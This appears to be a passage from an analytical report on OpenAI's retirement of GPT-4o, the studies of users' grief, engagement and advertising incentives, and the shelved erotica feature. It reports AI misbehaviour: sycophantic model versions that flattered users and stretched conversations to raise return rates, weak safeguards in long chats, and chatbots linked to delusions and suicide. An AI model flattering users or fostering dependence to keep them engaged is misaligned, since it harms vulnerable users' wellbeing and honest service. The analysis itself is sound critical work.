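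Naito's method is biased toward finding attachment, because ambiguous posts went into the more emotional category and a post about both a lost friend and a lost choice could count only once. The reported kappa of 0.82 is also too high if the coders disagreed on 18% of posts, as Naito also reports, because kappa discounts agreement by chance. If both coders used the categories about as often as they appear in the final results, 82% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70, which is still respectable.

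*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 6–14 August. Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten themes, which could overlap. About 27% of posts expressed a relationship with the model. One person wrote to a companion called Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Another said that a companion called Rui could not survive the switch: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

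Lai classifies 13% of posts as showing "instrumental dependency", or reliance on GPT-4o as a tool. One user, for example, called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". But judging by the totals for each theme, most of these posts fell under a theme about feeling valued and understood. Only 55, or 3.7% of all posts, fell under productivity.

Complaints about lost choice, such as one user's "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," were much more common than Lai's main analysis suggests. That analysis used a list of phrases, such as "no option" and "forced", to flag 72 posts as explicit complaints. When Lai checked the list against the two researchers' own judgments, 58.3% of the flags were correct, but the list caught only 12.3% of the posts the researchers had marked. The researchers must therefore have marked about 340 posts (72 × 0.583 ÷ 0.123), or 23% of the total, which is not far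 below the share about relationships.

Lai argues that this loss of choice turned private grief into a collective protest about rights. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, 52% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no coercive wording. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The posts are few, and the two phrase lists seem to overlap, since "removed without consent" is an example of coercive wording and "consent" of rights language.

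Wu's study is by far the largest, covering 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, classified the posts. It identified 22,879 posts with an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o and labeled each with up to two reasons.

| | Naito | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages are shares of | All posts | All posts | Posts that give a reason |
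| Attachment or relationship | 58% | 27% | 37% |
| Lost function | 4% (performance) | 4% (productivity) | 28% (no equivalent replacement) |
| Lost choice or rights | 5% (criticism of the company's control) | About 23% (explicit complaints) | 29% (user rights and legitimacy) |

The categories differ too much to compare the rows closely. Wu's 28%, for example, includes both people who found the new models colder and people who found them less capable. Still, relationships are the largest group in every column, although most posts in the two bigger studies are about something else or give no reason. Some users argued that GPT-4o was an accessibility aid for people with disabilities or chronic illness, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*.

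Among the protesters' posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% asked for access to GPT-4o, and about 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy. These numbers are provisional because Wu has not yet checked the coding of demands. So far, Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, using one human coder on 200 posts.

### What the grief is evidence of

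The posts show that some people were attached to GPT-4o in particular. After the switch, they still had the app, their old conversations and the companion's name, but they wrote that someone was missing. Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news magazine, described a woman who posted a video on Valentine's Day 2026 of herself reading a farewell letter to her virtual husband. She would have had little reason to do that if she had only wanted a chatbot to talk to.

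The number of people who felt this way is unknown. Researchers who search for #keep4o find people who objected strongly enough to join a campaign, and in Lai's sample, ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts. Wu counted 6,270 accounts over eight months, probably a small fraction of the people who still used GPT-4o. These searches miss users who were sad but didn't post about it, as well as those who weren't much bothered. Because the posts were public, some people may have exaggerated their grief to persuade OpenAI, and others may have hidden it for fear of ridicule.

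Users' grief over the withdrawal of GPT-4o does not show that their attachment had harmed them or anyone else. A post about missing GPT-4o contains no information about the writer's friends or job, so it can't establish emotional reliance as OpenAI defines it. People also grieve for pets and the café where they spent their evenings. A lack of grief doesn't rule out harm either, since someone whose marriage had suffered from nightly talks with GPT-4o might have felt relieved when it disappeared.

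The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, cried when he learned of GPT-4o's retirement and said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. His account deserves to be taken seriously, but it can't show whether another model would have helped him too. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. That may be largely because GPT-4o was the default model for so long. These accounts don't come from a sample that would let anyone compare how many people GPT-4o helped with how many it hurt.

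*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how safely successive GPT models respond, draws on research about companion apps to interpret the #keep4o protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost capability. The two are hard to separate, because a chatbot's manner is part of what it does. Someone who uses ChatGPT for comfort and finds the new model cold has judged its capability for that purpose, and may also be grieving.

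### Whether attachment justified the retirement

The safety case for retiring GPT-4o rests on its behavior in long conversations, such as the one with the fictional user Lee, where it did far worse than GPT-5.2. If users were more attached to GPT-4o than to other models, keeping it available left the most attached users at risk, because its safeguards were weaker.

Delay might also have made the problem harder to solve. Naito argues that once users see a model as a companion, they experience even a safety fix as the loss of someone close, so a company has only a limited time to change the model easily. One researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* went further and treated attachment that leads people to oppose a model's removal as a safety problem in its own right. This argument needs care, because people could use it to dismiss every complaint as a symptom of attachment, even though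 a user who objects to losing a tool she paid for may be right.

OpenAI's conduct is hard to reconcile with the argument for withdrawing GPT-4o on safety grounds. If the model was too risky for people who were attached to it, the company should not have spent six months selling it to the subscribers who most wanted it. If the risk was acceptable, perhaps because ChatGPT by then rerouted some sensitive conversations to other models, safety was a weak reason to withdraw it in February. OpenAI avoided this problem by giving low usage as its reason for the withdrawal.

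Opponents of the retirement argued that removing the model harmed users. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined posts about the end of relationships with AI companions in five Reddit communities devoted to them. It found the most intense grief among people who saw their companion as most human. People who thought a change could be reversed got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, while those who ended the relationship themselves found more closure. The last finding may partly reflect selection, since people who decide to leave are presumably readier to go. The finding about repeated attempts fits GPT-4o well, because OpenAI had restored the model within days in August, which gave users good reason to believe in January that another protest might work.

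Some opponents of the withdrawal also held that adults should choose for themselves which model they talk to. This is persuasive for most users, because preferring a warm chatbot is no sign of illness. It is less persuasive for someone with delusions, whose judgment of the model is part of the problem. It also doesn't mean that OpenAI must maintain an old model forever, but it does support ending access fairly, with enough time and help for people to make their own arrangements.

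Nobody has published data on how GPT-4o's users fared after the withdrawal. Some may have called a friend, and others may have spent their evenings rebuilding the companion elsewhere. OpenAI could have found out fairly easily by ending access in random order over two months, since everyone was going to lose the model anyway. During that time, it could have asked consenting users with and without access about their mood, their friends and their use of other chatbots.

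### How to end a product people are attached to

Under OpenAI's rules, the model should not encourage exclusive attachment, but the rules do not cover what the company should do when it withdraws a model people are already attached to. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that no major companion platform had deliberately designed an ending. They recommend that companies offer users clear closure and direct them toward other people.

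It is difficult for a company to offer users closure when it tells them the chatbot is not their partner. A farewell in which GPT-4o says it will miss them would deepen their attachment just as they lose the model, and would probably break OpenAI's rule against escalating closeness. Treating the retirement as a routine software update would do nothing for users who are grieving. A reasonable compromise would be a message in OpenAI's name that gives the date, explains how to save old conversations, acknowledges that some people will find this painful and suggests telling a friend about it.

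OpenAI wrote that losing GPT-4o would "feel frustrating for some users" and that it had not made the decision lightly. Some of its employees were less tactful. According to Wu, a member of its technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it "dies soon" in a November 2025 post that he later deleted. TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* reports that a developer shared a joke invitation to the model's funeral. Users also resented that OpenAI withdrew the model the day before Valentine's Day. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the date to mock them, but someone at the company could have noticed the timing.

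OpenAI offered users modest practical help. Old conversations and custom chatbots built on GPT-4o remained available and continued with a newer model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The announcement pointed users to the warmth and style settings but offered no tool for transferring a companion's personality. Some people copied their companions' memories and quirks to other models, such as Anthropic's Claude, though they told The Guardian that nothing compared to GPT-4o. Others built their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* three days before the withdrawal.

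These homemade versions may be riskier than what they replaced, because the API lacks ChatGPT's rerouting and break reminders. OpenAI had written that nothing would change in the API "at this time", but on 17 February it removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that had been updated to match the one in ChatGPT, according to Wu. The newest GPT-4o still available to developers dated from November 2024, so even people with the skill to rebuild a companion could not get back the model they had known in 2025.

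Notice was the clearest shortcoming. OpenAI had said that it restored GPT-4o partly because users needed more time to adapt, and then gave them fifteen days. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it in custom chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else. Later retirements varied:

| Model | Last day in ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | None |
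| GPT-4o, retirement | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 March 2026 | No earlier warning in the release notes |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

OpenAI had said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered the warmth people missed. It made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone" three days before it withdrew GPT-4o, and retired GPT-5.1 less than four weeks after the withdrawal. OpenAI may have warned users about GPT-5.1 somewhere other than its release notes, but the timing was still hard on those who had followed its advice, because anyone who had moved a companion to GPT-5.1 in February had to start again in March.

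The notice for GPT-4.5 and o3 was an improvement. But OpenAI gave the longest notice to users of o3, a reasoning model, and did not explain why they needed six times as long as people losing a model that some considered a friend.

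## Growth targets and the promise not to maximize time in the product

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it judges ChatGPT's success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". The post, which also introduced break reminders, appeared three days before the company first withdrew GPT-4o. But OpenAI also watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, and it expects people who find it helpful to subscribe "for the long haul".

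### Time per session and return rate

Time per session is how long a person stays on each visit. The return rate is the share of people who come back within a day, a week or a month. Four invented users, followed for 28 days, show how differently the two measures can rank the same people:

| User | Days with a visit | Visits on those days | Time per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accountant who checks formulas at work | 20 | 4 | 3 minutes |
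| A woman who plans a new kitchen and gets the plan she needs | 2 | 1 | 25 minutes |
| A widower who talks to ChatGPT every evening instead of his friends | 28 | 1 | 90 minutes |
| A student who asks for reassurance whenever she feels anxious | 28 | 8 | 3 minutes |

Measured by the number of days they visit, the widower and the student look like OpenAI's most satisfied customers. The woman with the kitchen looks like a customer OpenAI is losing, although she got exactly what she came for. Time per visit would single out the widower but would not distinguish the student from the accountant.

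OpenAI's other criterion, whether people did what they came for, is better in principle. The company wrote that it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, but did not describe the method. Even under a good measure of this kind, the widower might count as a success, because he got the company he came for.

### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, an investigation published in the *New York Times* in November 2025. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

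Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial among colleagues who were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the faulty GPT-4o update, daily and weekly return rates had become important measures.

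Employees called the released version of that update HH. Four of them said users in its trial were more likely to come back daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep the conversation going, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

OpenAI said that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Slack channel makes that harder to accept, unless the discussion there never became a formal test result.

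The rollback was also less complete than it appeared. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, partly because it didn't want to lose recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them.

In October 2025, the month OpenAI published its rule on real-world ties, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

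OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the *Times* that the company builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals" and watches whether they return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement". Wong's answer was close to the August post, and she didn't address the 5% goal.

That goal did not break the promise about time, because a person who visits for one minute counts as much as one who stays all night. It also can't have depended mainly on severe attachment. Suppose 10,000 people each use ChatGPT on ten days out of 28, for a total of 100,000 days. If 15 of them, matching OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, became attached and started visiting daily, they would add 270 days, or 0.27%. A 5% increase requires 5,000 additional days. Preventing these attachments would reduce OpenAI's growth very little, unless milder attachment is much more common than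 the estimate suggests.

The risk comes from how a company gets ordinary users to return slightly more often. A warmer, more agreeable model might do it, but the 15 use the same model, and their lives could get much worse without visibly changing the average.

### The "code red" and user signals

Altman declared a "code red" in early December 2025 and told employees that OpenAI would delay other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that Turley said the team wanted to make the assistant feel "more intuitive and personal".

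Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) described the memo in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. In the text that Low (2025) reposted, Altman tells staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. A passage quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to such signals. ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this training barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, so people's preference for GPT-4o was poor evidence that it had become more capable.

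Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* interprets the instruction as a decision to boost engagement even if the models become more sycophantic, which goes further than the memo's quoted words. "Better use" could also mean giving less weight to a quick thumbs-up and more to whether a person still values the advice a month later. By then OpenAI was also scoring its models for sycophancy in training, which it hadn't done in April. But the phrase is consistent with either reading, and the company wanted to get more out of the kind of data that had misled it eight months earlier.

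### Why subscriptions reward return visits

A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month however many messages she sends, while OpenAI pays for the computing power each message uses. Subscribers are therefore most profitable when they use ChatGPT briefly and keep their subscriptions. OpenAI's stated measures of success suit this business model well, so it gave up little in August 2025 by promising not to maximize time in the product.

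OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and still struggled with subscriber cancellations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). By December 2026, more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT through consumer and business plans, and the company was earning $10 billion a quarter, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

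Attachment makes people less likely to cancel, and so do some of ChatGPT's most useful features. Someone whose ChatGPT has remembered her work, family and health for two years has to start again if she switches to a competitor. OpenAI sells more memory as a benefit of ChatGPT Go, its $8 plan. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it also hopes that the choice of personalities will keep people coming back. A company with no interest in attachment would probably offer both features anyway, because people want them, but OpenAI has a financial reason to be slow to notice when they make people too attached.

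### What advertising changes

In 2024 Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced it would test ads below ChatGPT's answers for American adults on the free and Go plans.

Ads give OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations, because each additional answer is another place for an ad. This reason doesn't apply to subscribers on ad-free plans. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a system that interprets what a user wants over several turns, so a longer conversation may also produce a better-targeted ad.

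OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes the promise "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Keeping this promise can now cost the company revenue, so it means more than the August version did. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought it would be harder to keep than OpenAI's other promises about ads.

The January post and a help page from OpenAI set these limits:

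| Situation | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| Conversations about personal health, mental health or politics | No ads nearby |
| Users who say they are under 18, or whom OpenAI predicts to be | No ads |
| Advertisers in health and financial services | Allowed if they meet strict criteria, but not near sensitive conversations |
| Political advertising | Not allowed |
| ChatGPT's answers | Ads must not influence them |

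The first rule depends on what OpenAI considers sensitive. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) criticizes the company for not defining "sensitive" and points out that most conversations will fall outside the named topics. Without further restrictions, someone who asks how to wind down after a stressful day could see an ad for alcohol delivery.

This uncertainty matters for emotional reliance because an attached user may rarely discuss mental health. She may tell ChatGPT about her day, ask what to cook for one person, and choose a film with it. None of the published limits mentions attachment. If OpenAI treated signs of attachment as sensitive, it would earn no ad revenue from conversations with those signs, which would improve its incentives.

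The first rule also governs only where ads appear. Unless users turn personalization off, OpenAI selects ads using information from both current and past chats, according to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, aggregoctt's copy of an Ars Technica report. The rule therefore leaves open whether a conversation about loneliness can affect the ads shown in later chats.

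Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, resigned over the ads on 9 February 2026. She was concerned that advertising gives OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules", as Gizmodo quotes her, though she did not object to advertising itself, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). According to aggregoctt, she also cited reports that OpenAI tries to increase its number of daily users, and thought it probably did so by making ChatGPT flatter them more. The reports support the claim about daily users. The claim about flattery is her inference, and by 2026 OpenAI was training its models against sycophancy, but her argument about incentives doesn't depend on that claim.

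The advertising business has since grown quickly, reaching $1 billion in annualized revenue in under 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October it covered 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had tried it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. But $1 billion is only about 2.5% of OpenAI's annual revenue at a rate of $10 billion a quarter, so subscriptions and business customers still matter far more to the company.

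AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* reports that OpenAI first predicted $2.4 billion in ad revenue for 2026. It also reports that the ads have become harder to recognize. They first appeared in a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label, but the latest format has no box and only a small label off to the side. OpenAI says its ads are still distinct from ChatGPT's answers. There is no public evidence that ads have made conversations longer, but the change in labeling shows how a company can gradually weaken a promise while still claiming to keep it.

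### Offers to continue and agents that start the conversation

ChatGPT often ends an answer by offering to do something else. After planning a trip, it might offer a packing list. This saves the user from having to ask but also lengthens the session, and the Model Behavior team had complained that HH was too eager to keep people talking. OpenAI has since reduced the teaser phrases in one of its models, though testers still found invitations to keep talking in conversations with distressed teenagers.

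OpenAI could measure the value of these offers by leaving them out at random. If people who didn't see the offer often asked for a packing list anyway, the offer was probably useful. If they closed the app just as satisfied, the offer mostly added to their time in the app.

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", personal agents that are always on and act without a prompt, and they became available on the $20 plan in December. According to Mediasat, a dot can monitor a user's email and calendar and point out changes she may have missed. Dots could reduce the time people spend in ChatGPT, as OpenAI had hoped in August 2025 when it described agents that work while the user is elsewhere. But they also make the return rate a weaker measure of usefulness, because a person who opens ChatGPT after an alert from a dot has returned without a question of her own. OpenAI would need to count such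 visits separately.

### Evidence that people return because ChatGPT is useful

Most people who return to ChatGPT probably do so because it helps them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a study of 1.5 million conversations, which found that people mainly use it for everyday tasks such as seeking information and practical guidance. OpenAI's March 2025 research also found few signs of emotion in most conversations.

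There is also evidence that OpenAI accepted some loss of engagement for safety. It withdrew HH within days, although users had been more likely to come back to that version daily. It kept GPT-5 as the default model although, according to employees, Turley had said the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Kashmir Hill, quoted in varunprajan's *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, wrote that the safer chatbot came with "a tradeoff: less usage". The size of that loss is not public.

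The total number of users neither confirms nor refutes it. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the figures OpenAI has disclosed:

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| July 2025 | About 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million |
| End of August 2026 | Over 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

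ChatGPT gained 300 million weekly users in the six months to October 2025, but only about 200 million in the next eleven months. Growth slowed around the time GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, so OpenAI may have lost users because the new model was less flattering. Growing competition from Google, which had prompted the code red, could also explain the slowdown. Growth sped up again in the autumn of 2026, although OpenAI is not known to have made its models more flattering again.

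OpenAI published more detailed figures in June 2026. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages per day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The company presented this as deeper and broader use. The task figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it cannot fall. Messages per day would rise for an accountant who found new uses for ChatGPT, but also for a student who needed more and more reassurance.

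### Evidence that the measure rewards attachment

A company can reward attachment without intending to if its staff test several versions of a model and keep the one that brings people back. If one version makes some users dependent, their daily visits raise its return rate, which includes no penalty for dependence. HH is the best evidence that this can happen, because users returned to it more often and OpenAI soon judged it unfit for release.

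Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the March 2025 studies later found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated mental health crises but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. A user who overcame that feeling might visit less often, so the return rate gives OpenAI no reason to fix this fault.

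OpenAI has added checks to counterbalance the rate at which users return, including its reliance test and the search for undesirable answers in live trials. Their effect depends on what the company does when a popular version fails them. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant although it scored worse on reliance than the model it replaced, but outsiders don't know how the two models compared on return visits.

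Four kinds of data would help decide between the two explanations:

| Data | Result that points to usefulness | Result that points to attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Extra visits that a new version brings, by type of conversation | They are mostly practical requests | They are mostly personal talk by users with signs of attachment |
| Launch decisions in which return rate and reliance score disagreed | OpenAI usually chose the safer version | OpenAI usually chose the more popular one |
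| A six-month trial that randomly assigns people a warmer or cooler model | The warmer model's users return more and see friends as often | They return more and see friends less |
| A survey of daily users | Most are glad of their visits | Many want to cut down and can't |

The trial would be the most convincing because it could establish cause, but it would take the longest. OpenAI should already have the launch data, because it has scored new models for reliance since October 2025 and compares versions on real users before release. For each launch, it could publish the change in daily return next to the change in the reliance score without revealing anything about individual users.

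## Adult content and the principle of adult freedom

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, probably from December. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and in March 2026 put it on hold indefinitely. The plan conflicted with the company's work on emotional reliance because it would have allowed sexual and romantic conversations with a model that OpenAI was training not to deepen users' attachment.

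### What Altman promised

OpenAI had considered allowing erotica since at least May 2024, when it raised the possibility of doing so "in age-appropriate contexts" in the first draft of its Model Spec. Joanne Jang, who helped write the draft, wanted people to have as much control as the law and other people's rights permit, but ruled out deepfakes (Michigan Public, 2024). In August 2025 Altman sounded more reluctant. He said on a podcast that some products would "juice growth" but conflict with OpenAI's long-term goals, and that he was proud the company had not added a "sex bot avatar" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

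The October post appeared hours after OpenAI introduced its expert council. Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it less enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he said OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now safely relax most restrictions. He added that ChatGPT would act like a friend for anyone who wanted that, but "not because we are usage-maxxing".

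Altman didn't strictly contradict what he had said in August, because erotic text that a user requests is not an avatar. But he had been proud of resisting the temptation of growth and revenue, and he also suggested that erotica would increase both, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

His claim about mental health had some basis, because the version of GPT-5 released eleven days earlier did much better than its predecessor on OpenAI's reliance test. But that model had tight limits on erotica, so the result couldn't show how, once OpenAI lifted those limits, ChatGPT would treat a user who was emotionally attached to it.

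The businessman Mark Cuban objected that OpenAI could not keep minors out reliably enough, and that nobody yet knew how addictive language models can be. Altman replied that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its plan to the age limits on R-rated films. Futurism reported that he also said the company would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from others. According to Fortune (2025), he had not expected the remark about erotica to attract so much attention.

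### The council's objection

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. According to the *Journal*'s March report, the members unanimously objected that AI-generated erotica could lead users into unhealthy emotional dependence, and that minors would find ways to access it. One member referred to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

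The phrase is crude, but it describes a real difficulty. Someone who has suicidal thoughts after months with an erotic persona is likely to mention them to that persona in a long conversation, where OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards are weaker. If the router then passes the message to a more cautious model, the persona may suddenly sound like a counselor instead of a lover.

Employees had related worries about compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme material, and the displacement of real relationships. The last is closest to what OpenAI means by emotional reliance. TechRadar reported that Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job in early 2026 soon after raising concerns about the plan. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and cited an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false". The public record doesn't show which account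 is right.

OpenAI told the *Journal* that the feature would produce "smut rather than pornography" and that ChatGPT would encourage users to seek real-world relationships, as Tangermann reported in *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”*. At launch, it planned to allow only erotic text, not images, voice or video. These limits address some dangers, such as sexual images of real people, but do less about attachment, because many of the people who mourned GPT-4o had built their relationships mainly through text.

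### From December to no date at all

OpenAI first moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. It did not begin predicting users' ages until January, which probably explains much of this delay. In early March it postponed the launch again, without setting a new date. A spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, including intelligence, personality and a more proactive ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. The spokesperson said the company still believed in treating adults like adults, but "getting the experience right will take more time".

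On 26 March OpenAI confirmed a *Financial Times* report that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. It said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Within a month, its public reason had changed from other priorities to something close to the council's objection.

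The council may have influenced the decision, but there were other reasons that would have been enough on their own. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) relays the *Financial Times*' account of them. The models had been trained to avoid sexual content, and engineers had trouble getting them to produce it reliably. Models trained on sexual material also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". OpenAI had also announced that week that it would close Sora, its video generator, as it cut back on side projects.

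The order of events suggests that the council's advice alone was not enough to stop the feature. OpenAI kept working on it after hearing the council's unanimous objection in January, and stopped only after the technical problems and the investors' doubts added to the case against it.

In September 2026, the project still had no launch date and ChatGPT's existing limits still applied to requests for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have revived the plan by mid-November.

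### The case for adult freedom

Altman stated the principle most fully in his September 2025 post on teenagers, where he described it as extending freedom "as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else’s freedom". It is a strong argument for allowing erotica. An adult may buy an erotic novel without explaining why, and a company that refuses to write one for her is putting its judgment about her private life ahead of her own. Her request need not involve anyone else. She may also have good reasons that a general rule can't anticipate, such as a disability that makes dating difficult or a wish to explore a desire she isn't ready to discuss with her husband.

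Privacy is another reason to treat all adults alike. To decide which adults were emotionally healthy enough for erotica, OpenAI would have to examine their most intimate conversations, which Altman wants the law to protect. A single rule for all adults requires much less surveillance.

A strict ban would also make a writing assistant less useful to novelists, because sex is an ordinary subject in novels. Altman had already accepted this reasoning for adults' stories about suicide.

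Most people who used the feature would probably come to no harm. Suppose one in ten (an invented figure) of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users wanted erotica, and that all 1.2 million users whom OpenAI estimated to show heightened attachment were among them. Attached users would then make up 1.5% of this group. A ban would restrict about 66 people who show no such attachment for each one it might protect. It might not protect even that one, because users whom ChatGPT turns away can go to xAI's Grok, which already offers companions designed for sexual role-play.

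However, this calculation uses attachment rates from a version of ChatGPT that restricted erotica, and allowing erotica might raise those rates. The harm could also be severe for a few people while the benefit to everyone else was modest, which is a common reason to restrict a product that most people use safely. And ChatGPT would reach many people who would never look for a companion app. For example, a man who uses it for spreadsheets could start a sexual conversation with it when it has already stored details about his divorce.

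The argument is stronger for stories than for role-play, and OpenAI's comparison with "smut" also fits stories much better. The reader of an erotic novel follows two characters, and the book ends. In role-play, the character addresses the user by name, remembers the previous night's conversation and is available again the next day.

### Whether sexual role-play deepens attachment

Nobody seems to know how much sexual role-play adds to users' attachment to chatbots. OpenAI cited a lack of hard data on the effects of intimate AI chats when it shelved its planned erotic chatbot, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026).

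Adult content could plausibly increase emotional reliance. Sex gives users another reason to return, and a chatbot lover that is never tired or offended may make human partners seem like hard work. Shame may keep users from telling friends about the habit, so nobody close to them notices when it starts to replace other things. Nicholls and colleagues cited chat logs that link returned affection to longer conversations, but this is weaker evidence because affection is not the same as sex.

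Other evidence suggests that erotica isn't necessary for attachment. Adam Raine's messages about his only friend were not romantic, and some of GPT-4o's users grieved for companions they valued for comfort or understanding. If memory and constant warmth cause most of the attachment, a ban on erotica would leave most of the problem in place, and allowing erotica might add little to it. Guingrich and Graziano's trial found no significant harm from a companion chatbot, but it did not test sexual role-play separately.

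Surveys of how common such relationships are can't settle the question either. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions one by Vantage Point Counseling Services, in which nearly one in three of 1,012 American adults said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. That is much higher than the rate at which OpenAI found emotional signs in ChatGPT conversations, even considering that the survey covered all chatbots and people's whole lives. Some respondents may have counted a single flirtatious chat. The figure also doesn't show whether the relationships made anyone more dependent.

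OpenAI's promised research would have to separate the effects of sexual content from those of affection. A useful trial would randomly assign consenting adults to erotic stories, a chatbot acting as an erotic partner, or one acting as an affectionate partner without sexual content, and follow their friendships and relationships for several months. If only the two partner groups became more dependent, OpenAI could allow erotic fiction and restrict partner personas, including nonsexual ones.

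### A partner persona under both policies

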